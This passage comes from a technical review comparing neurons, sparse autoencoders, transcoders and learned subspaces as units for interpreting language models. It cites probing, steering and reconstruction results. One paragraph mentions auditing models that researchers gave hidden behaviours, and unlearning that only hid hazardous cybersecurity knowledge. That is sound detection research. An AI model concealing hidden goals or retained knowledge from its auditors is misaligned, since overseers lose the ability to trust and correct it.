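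*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes could predict from the first few reasoning tokens whether a solution would be correct. This doesn't mean that the model had already chosen its answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), researchers elicited answers directly during the reasoning. These answers changed considerably and usually became stably correct only near the end.

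Changes in a model's preferred action may also have a distinct pattern of activity. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) grouped the activity for each sentence of reasoning into clusters without labels. Several clusters were more common when the preferred action changed, and they were the same whether it changed from the best action to a worse one or back again. These clusters therefore seem to mark revision in general rather than the discovery of an error.

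### Differences in experimental access

One of the main reasons to decode from populations in cortex is that a recording picks up only a small sample of noisy cells. That reason doesn't apply to an open model, where a researcher can read every unit exactly. If a single MLP neuron tracked the provisional answer, a researcher could follow the answer from that neuron's activity on a single run. The studies of reasoning models used the residual stream or forced answers, so they don't show whether such neurons exist or whether the provisional answer is spread over thousands of neurons.

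A cortical decoder's errors come partly from noise, but a probe makes the same error every time it is given the same activity. Repeating the run therefore doesn't show what the probe is responding to, so researchers have to vary the wording of the question or the order of the options.

Researchers can restart a language model repeatedly from exactly the same point, which allows experiments that are impossible in an animal, where a neuroscientist sees only one continuation of each trial. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines the model's state at any point in its reasoning as the probability of each final answer, averaged over every way the reasoning could continue. A researcher can estimate these probabilities by restarting the model many times from the same token. If 70 of 100 continuations end in answer A, the estimate for A is 70%, with a standard error of about 5 points. The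 researcher can also change one neuron's activation before restarting and compare the continuations with and without the change.

A language model processes each token through all its layers, so its provisional answer can change between layers as well as between tokens. The text it writes also becomes part of its input, so a sentence that begins "But in Python 3" may report a change in that answer, cause one, or do both. Researchers could help separate these possibilities by editing the sentence while leaving the earlier text alone, or by changing the model's activity while keeping the text fixed.

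Probes, swaps and forced answers all require the researcher to name the variable in advance. Other methods translate a model's activity into text, so they could reveal something nobody had thought to look for. One example, given by Han and colleagues, is Patchscopes, which uses the model itself to decode its activity. A fluent translation could repeat what is obvious from the prompt, or describe information the model doesn't use, so it needs the same tests as a probe.

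## Comparing neurons with learned features

A researcher can also look for units without naming a variable in advance, by training a second network to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features. According to a 2023 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal of interpretability research, this might work even under superposition because, if only a few features are active at once, one can often work out which ones produced the activity. Compressed sensing uses the same principle to recover a signal that is mostly zeros from a few measurements.

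### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns a layer's activity *x* into a long list of feature activations *f*, then tries to rebuild *x* from them:

*f* = TopK(*Ex* + *b*)

rebuilt activity = *Df* + *c*

Each feature has an encoder vector, which is a row of *E* and determines what activates the feature, and a decoder vector, which is a column of *D* and determines what the feature adds to the rebuilt activity. TopK keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts *E* and *D* to reduce the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activity. JumpReLU, the main alternative to TopK, gives each feature a threshold and sets activations below it to zero. Its training also penalizes active features.

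A transcoder has the same structure, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its features can therefore replace the neurons when a researcher traces a circuit.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained transcoders on a layer of Gemma 3 4B that has 10,240 neurons. The transcoders ranged from about 32,000 to about a million features, with 64 active on each token in the main comparison. Each run used about 490 million tokens, over 15,000 steps of 256 passages with 128 tokens each.

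### What can go wrong in training

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) never reconstructs a model's activity exactly, and the error affects the model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into the residual stream usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate relies on extrapolated scaling curves, and newer SAEs may do better. But it covers an SAE at only one layer, and tracing a circuit of features requires SAEs at many layers.

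The features an SAE learns also depend on how many the researcher allows. A small SAE may have one feature for mathematics where a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. Neither SAE is wrong, so the number of features is a poor guide to how many concepts the model has.

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. Suppose an SAE has one feature for months and another for December. Both should be active on the word "December". But if the decoder vector for December already includes the month direction, the December feature can reconstruct the same activity alone. Training for sparsity favours this solution, so the month feature stops firing on "December", and its description is wrong for that word. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neither splitting nor absorption in their ordinary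 transcoders, though some of their changes to the training could cause both.

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learned mostly different features when only their random starting weights differed. A feature that appears in one run but not another may therefore reflect the starting weights as much as the language model.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested this kind of training in a case where they knew which units it should find. They trained a new MLP to imitate one of Gemma's, with the same design and number of neurons. It reproduced only 72.6% of the original neurons. A version with an eighth as many neurons reproduced 0.9% of them, out of a possible 12.5%, yet it explained 85% of the variance in the layer's output. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a second network has found the units the model uses.

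### Features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski mainly asked how much a transcoder's features differ from the neurons they replace. They examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

To compare a feature with a neuron, they needed an encoder and a decoder vector for the neuron. The decoder is simply its output vector *w*. The encoder is less obvious because a gated neuron has both a gate vector *g* and an up vector *u*. When the gate is wide open, the activation is roughly (*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*), and the change in *x* that raises it fastest is

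(*u* · *x*) *g* + (*g* · *x*) *u*

If the gate and up inputs are both 4, the change that increases the activation fastest is 4(*g* + *u*). If the gate input is 4 and the up input is −4, the activation is about −16, and the change that decreases it fastest is 4(*g* − *u*). Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign of the activation, with *g* + *u* and *g* − *u* as their encoders.

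A transcoder feature is called a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of the same neuron. The usual threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Gemma 3 4B's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, so a random vector's best match among a layer's 20,480 signed neurons would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

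By this standard, neuron features accounted for more than half of all feature activations in the later half of the model in seven of the 13 transcoders. Across all 13, the share ranged from 14% to 59% in the later half and from 10% to 46% in the earlier half. The paper also reports shares of 58% to 83% for four Gemma models, but those come from a single layer about two-thirds of the way through each model and use a looser threshold of 0.6.

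Neuron features make up a much smaller share of the dictionary, the full set of features, than of the activations. In the later layers of one Gemma 3 4B transcoder, they were 7% of the features but 53% of the activations, because they fire far more often than other features. They also matter for tracing outputs. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the units in the traced circuits for all but one transcoder.

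### Which features come back in a second run

A feature that recurs in a second training run is more likely to reflect the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, with different random starting weights, and counted the features in one run that had a close match in the other:

| Training method and width | Features that recur | Neuron features | Both |
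|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 features | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| TopK, 1 million features | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 features | 67,000 | 13,000 | At most 13,000 |

With TopK, more than 90% of neuron features recurred in a second run, but in the widest transcoder only about 1% of the other features did. Making the transcoder 32 times wider only roughly doubled the number of recurring features, so most of the features added by the extra width would not recur.

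With JumpReLU, by contrast, at least 54,000 features recurred without matching any one neuron, four times the total number of neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, which fits their TopK results much better than their JumpReLU results. They have not explained the recurring features that match no neuron, and most of the 13 published transcoders use JumpReLU.

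The starting weights help explain the difference. In TopK training, many of the other features stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, while neuron features moved far from theirs. When the researchers started the encoders at neuron directions, 92% of features ended up with an encoder at least moderately similar to a neuron's, compared with 11% before. The new transcoders reconstructed the layer's output about as well as the original ones, so reconstruction alone does not determine which features training finds. In the JumpReLU run, most active features moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched neurons.

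A further test compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input, using the Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output changes with each input. The two Jacobians had a similarity of about 0.3. The similarity was the same using only the neuron features, and about 0.05 using only the others. Neuron features therefore account for nearly all of the transcoder's similarity to the MLP for small changes, though larger changes, such as removing a feature, could give a different result.

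### The same circuits in neurons and features

Learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku track the number of characters in a line. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar features in Gemma 3 4B to see whether single neurons can do the same. At layer 20, seven of the eight clearest features had a tuning curve much like that of a single neuron. But across all layers, only 27 of 142 candidate features corresponded to single neurons, though the filter for candidates was loose.

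Shabalin and Piotrowski also returned to the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. In one published transcoder, 87 features write strongly to the same subspace. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy on sums from 94% to 31%, while removing the neurons themselves lowered it to 24%. Of these features, 63 have decoders that closely match a neuron's. They regard the other 24 as artefacts of training because removing them had no noticeable effect.

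Their numbers make that doubtful. Removing the 63 alone left accuracy at 75%, so about 45 percentage points of the drop appeared only when both groups were removed. The two groups may be partly redundant, like the neurons that follow "an".

Sometimes a learned feature is clearer than any neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One also responds to "transparent", one to colours in general and one to similar-sounding pieces of words, such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had two features that responded strongly only to "red". The decoder of one was close to a weighted sum of four neurons:

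0.68 × neuron 5039 + 0.38 × neuron 7405 + 0.15 × neuron 10100 + 0.09 × neuron 4137

This sum had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The feature is roughly a weighted group of neurons, and it separates a meaning that the individual neurons mix with others. But a published transcoder for the same layer had only features that matched individual neurons at this point in the circuit, so even this example depends on which transcoder is used.

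### Predicting the text or rebuilding the activity

An MLP can serve as its own transcoder if one keeps only its most active neurons on each token. In Gemma 3 4B, the error was at first larger than the variance of the layer's output, so always guessing the average output would have been more accurate. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single matrix for each layer to correct the combined output of the neurons that were kept.

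With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original predictions than with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence. This held across the models tested. But the corrected neurons reconstructed the layer's output much less accurately than transcoders did.

The two measures can give conflicting results because later layers do not use every part of the activity equally. Suppose a layer's output has two coordinates, one ranging from −10 to 10 and the other from −1 to 1, and only the second affects the next-word prediction. Dropping the second coordinate leaves 1% of the variance unexplained but removes all the information the prediction depends on. Halving the first coordinate instead leaves 25% unexplained without changing the prediction.

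Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to preserve the model's predictions, which gives neurons an advantage in this comparison over any transcoder trained only to rebuild activity. They also measured how much of a traced circuit runs through the listed units instead of through unexplained error. With between 10 and 100 units per token, Google DeepMind's published Gemma transcoders scored higher than neurons on this measure, but TopK transcoders did not.

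### Coherence at the top and across the range

To compare how coherent the units are, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked it which of the two units a new passage activates. If a unit's passages have nothing in common, the model can only guess.

Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when all the passages came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse when the passages came from the whole range. This supports describing a neuron by its strong activations, as Tigges and colleagues do, but it also means a short description leaves out more of a neuron's activity than of a learned feature's.

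*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 481 participants and two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants looked at the images that most strongly activated a unit, then tried to recognise the same pattern in new images. Learned features were consistently easier to recognise than neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16 only when the researchers used learned features, so comparing models by their neurons alone can be misleading.

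This experiment is the best evidence from human judges against using neurons as the unit of analysis, but both networks it tested are older image classifiers. Its result may not carry over to newer designs, because Cammarata found that changing an image model's architecture made almost all the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. A similar experiment on a recent language model, with human judges and passages from across the activation range, would be more informative.

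### Finding a concept with one unit

Sparse probing tests how well a few units can detect a named concept. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 classification tasks on topics including sentiment, toxicity and programming languages. They found that SAE features did not outperform ordinary logistic regression on a model's activity. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same tasks to compare neurons with transcoder features.

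With one unit per task, neurons did better on average than learned features in all eight models. Their advantage in area under the ROC curve, the measure also used in the experiments on motion, was between about 0.01 and 0.07. In one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, neurons scored higher on 79 tasks, the transcoder scored higher on 15, and 19 were ties. The gap shrank when the probes could use more units. The researchers chose the layer with the best test score for each task, so the scores for both kinds of unit are probably a little too high.

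Transcoder features were better than neurons at detecting particular two-word phrases. For 1,500 phrases such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers for the unit that best distinguished the phrase from text containing only one of the two words. They then checked whether the passage that activated the unit most strongly contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, the passage contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases when the unit was a transcoder feature, and in none when it was a neuron.

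A small group of neurons could still detect the phrases. In the model's first layer, the best single neuron scored 0.89 on average and the best single feature scored 0.99, but groups of eight neurons and groups of eight features both scored above 0.99. A phrase may therefore be easy to detect from a few neurons together even if no single neuron is specific to it. The result also shows that a unit can score well in a probe without being specific to the concept.

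The 75.6% figure also depends on the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder trained to arrange its features from general to specific matched 21.7% of phrases, while an ordinary one with similar probe scores matched 2.6% and neurons matched 0.6%. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, neurons in the experts matched 20.1%, perhaps because the model has many more neurons.

### Changing what the model does

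The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) includes a test of how well different methods locate a named variable. Methods are judged by whether swapping the variable changes the answer as predicted. Distributed alignment search did best, and SAE features did no better than the original coordinates of the activity. The benchmark calls these coordinates neurons, but they are entries in vectors such as the residual stream, not MLP neurons. The result is therefore stronger evidence against SAEs than for MLP neurons.

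SAEs have also been disappointing for steering models, which means changing a model's activity to produce a desired kind of output. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other steering methods in *AXBENCH* and found that even simple baselines did better.

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons for the same purposes. They used a Claude agent or a similarity search to choose neurons based on their descriptions, their top passages and the words they promote, without labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

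Neurons have the practical advantage of keeping their place when a developer trains a model further. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with its earlier version in models that researchers had given hidden behaviours, and the comparison helped an auditor find those behaviours. Training SAEs separately on the two models would make it hard to tell a change in the model from a difference between SAE training runs. Shone and Dunlap also examined models whose developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most of the methods appeared only to hide it.

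Shabalin and Piotrowski changed a language model's behaviour by editing neurons directly. Gemma 3 27B often gives frustrated or apologetic replies when a user repeatedly rejects its answers to impossible puzzles. They traced this to 41 neurons and multiplied those neurons' output weights by −4. The share of conversations that a judge model rated at least 5 out of 10 for distress fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general tests stayed the same. This shows that the neurons influence the behaviour, but much of it remained after the edit.

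A learned feature can have a plausible label but lack the expected effect, so descriptions alone can fail to identify the feature that matters. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2026 collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. One group, for a question about the colour of a sapphire, had three features that all seemed related to blue. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when the researchers multiplied its activation by a negative number. They chose the groups for this property, so the test does not show how common the problem is.

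Steering can also mislead when the unit is a direction or a subspace. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked well for one task, but whose sum steered the model towards an unrelated task. Ordinary steering vectors may rarely behave like this, since Hewitt trained these vectors to do so. Still, a direction may not have the same meaning at different strengths, and this also applies to a neuron's output vector if a researcher pushes the neuron's activation far beyond its normal range.

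### Which unit suits which purpose

No unit did best on every test, so the choice depends on what the researcher wants to know:

| Unit | Purpose | What speaks for it | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Finding what one part of the model adds, or comparing a model before and after further training | It needs no extra training, and its strong activations are about as coherent as a transcoder feature's | Its weaker activations matter but do not fit the description, or changing it does not have the expected effect |
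| Neuron group | Explaining one output or one kind of output | Six neurons account for most of what their layers contribute after "an", and 28 for most of what one MLP adds to a sum | A random group of the same size does as well, removing the group changes little, or the list runs to thousands of neurons |
| Learned feature | Searching for narrow concepts that nobody has named in advance | In Gemma 3 4B, transcoder features matched 75.6% of two-word phrases and single neurons matched none | A second training run does not find it, it does not steer as its description implies, or the model predicts much worse with the reconstruction in place |
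| Learned subspace | Testing whether a model uses a particular variable | Distributed alignment search did best at locating variables in the benchmark and led to the addition neurons | The swap works only through a normally dormant pathway, fails on new prompts, or has a different kind of effect at another strength |
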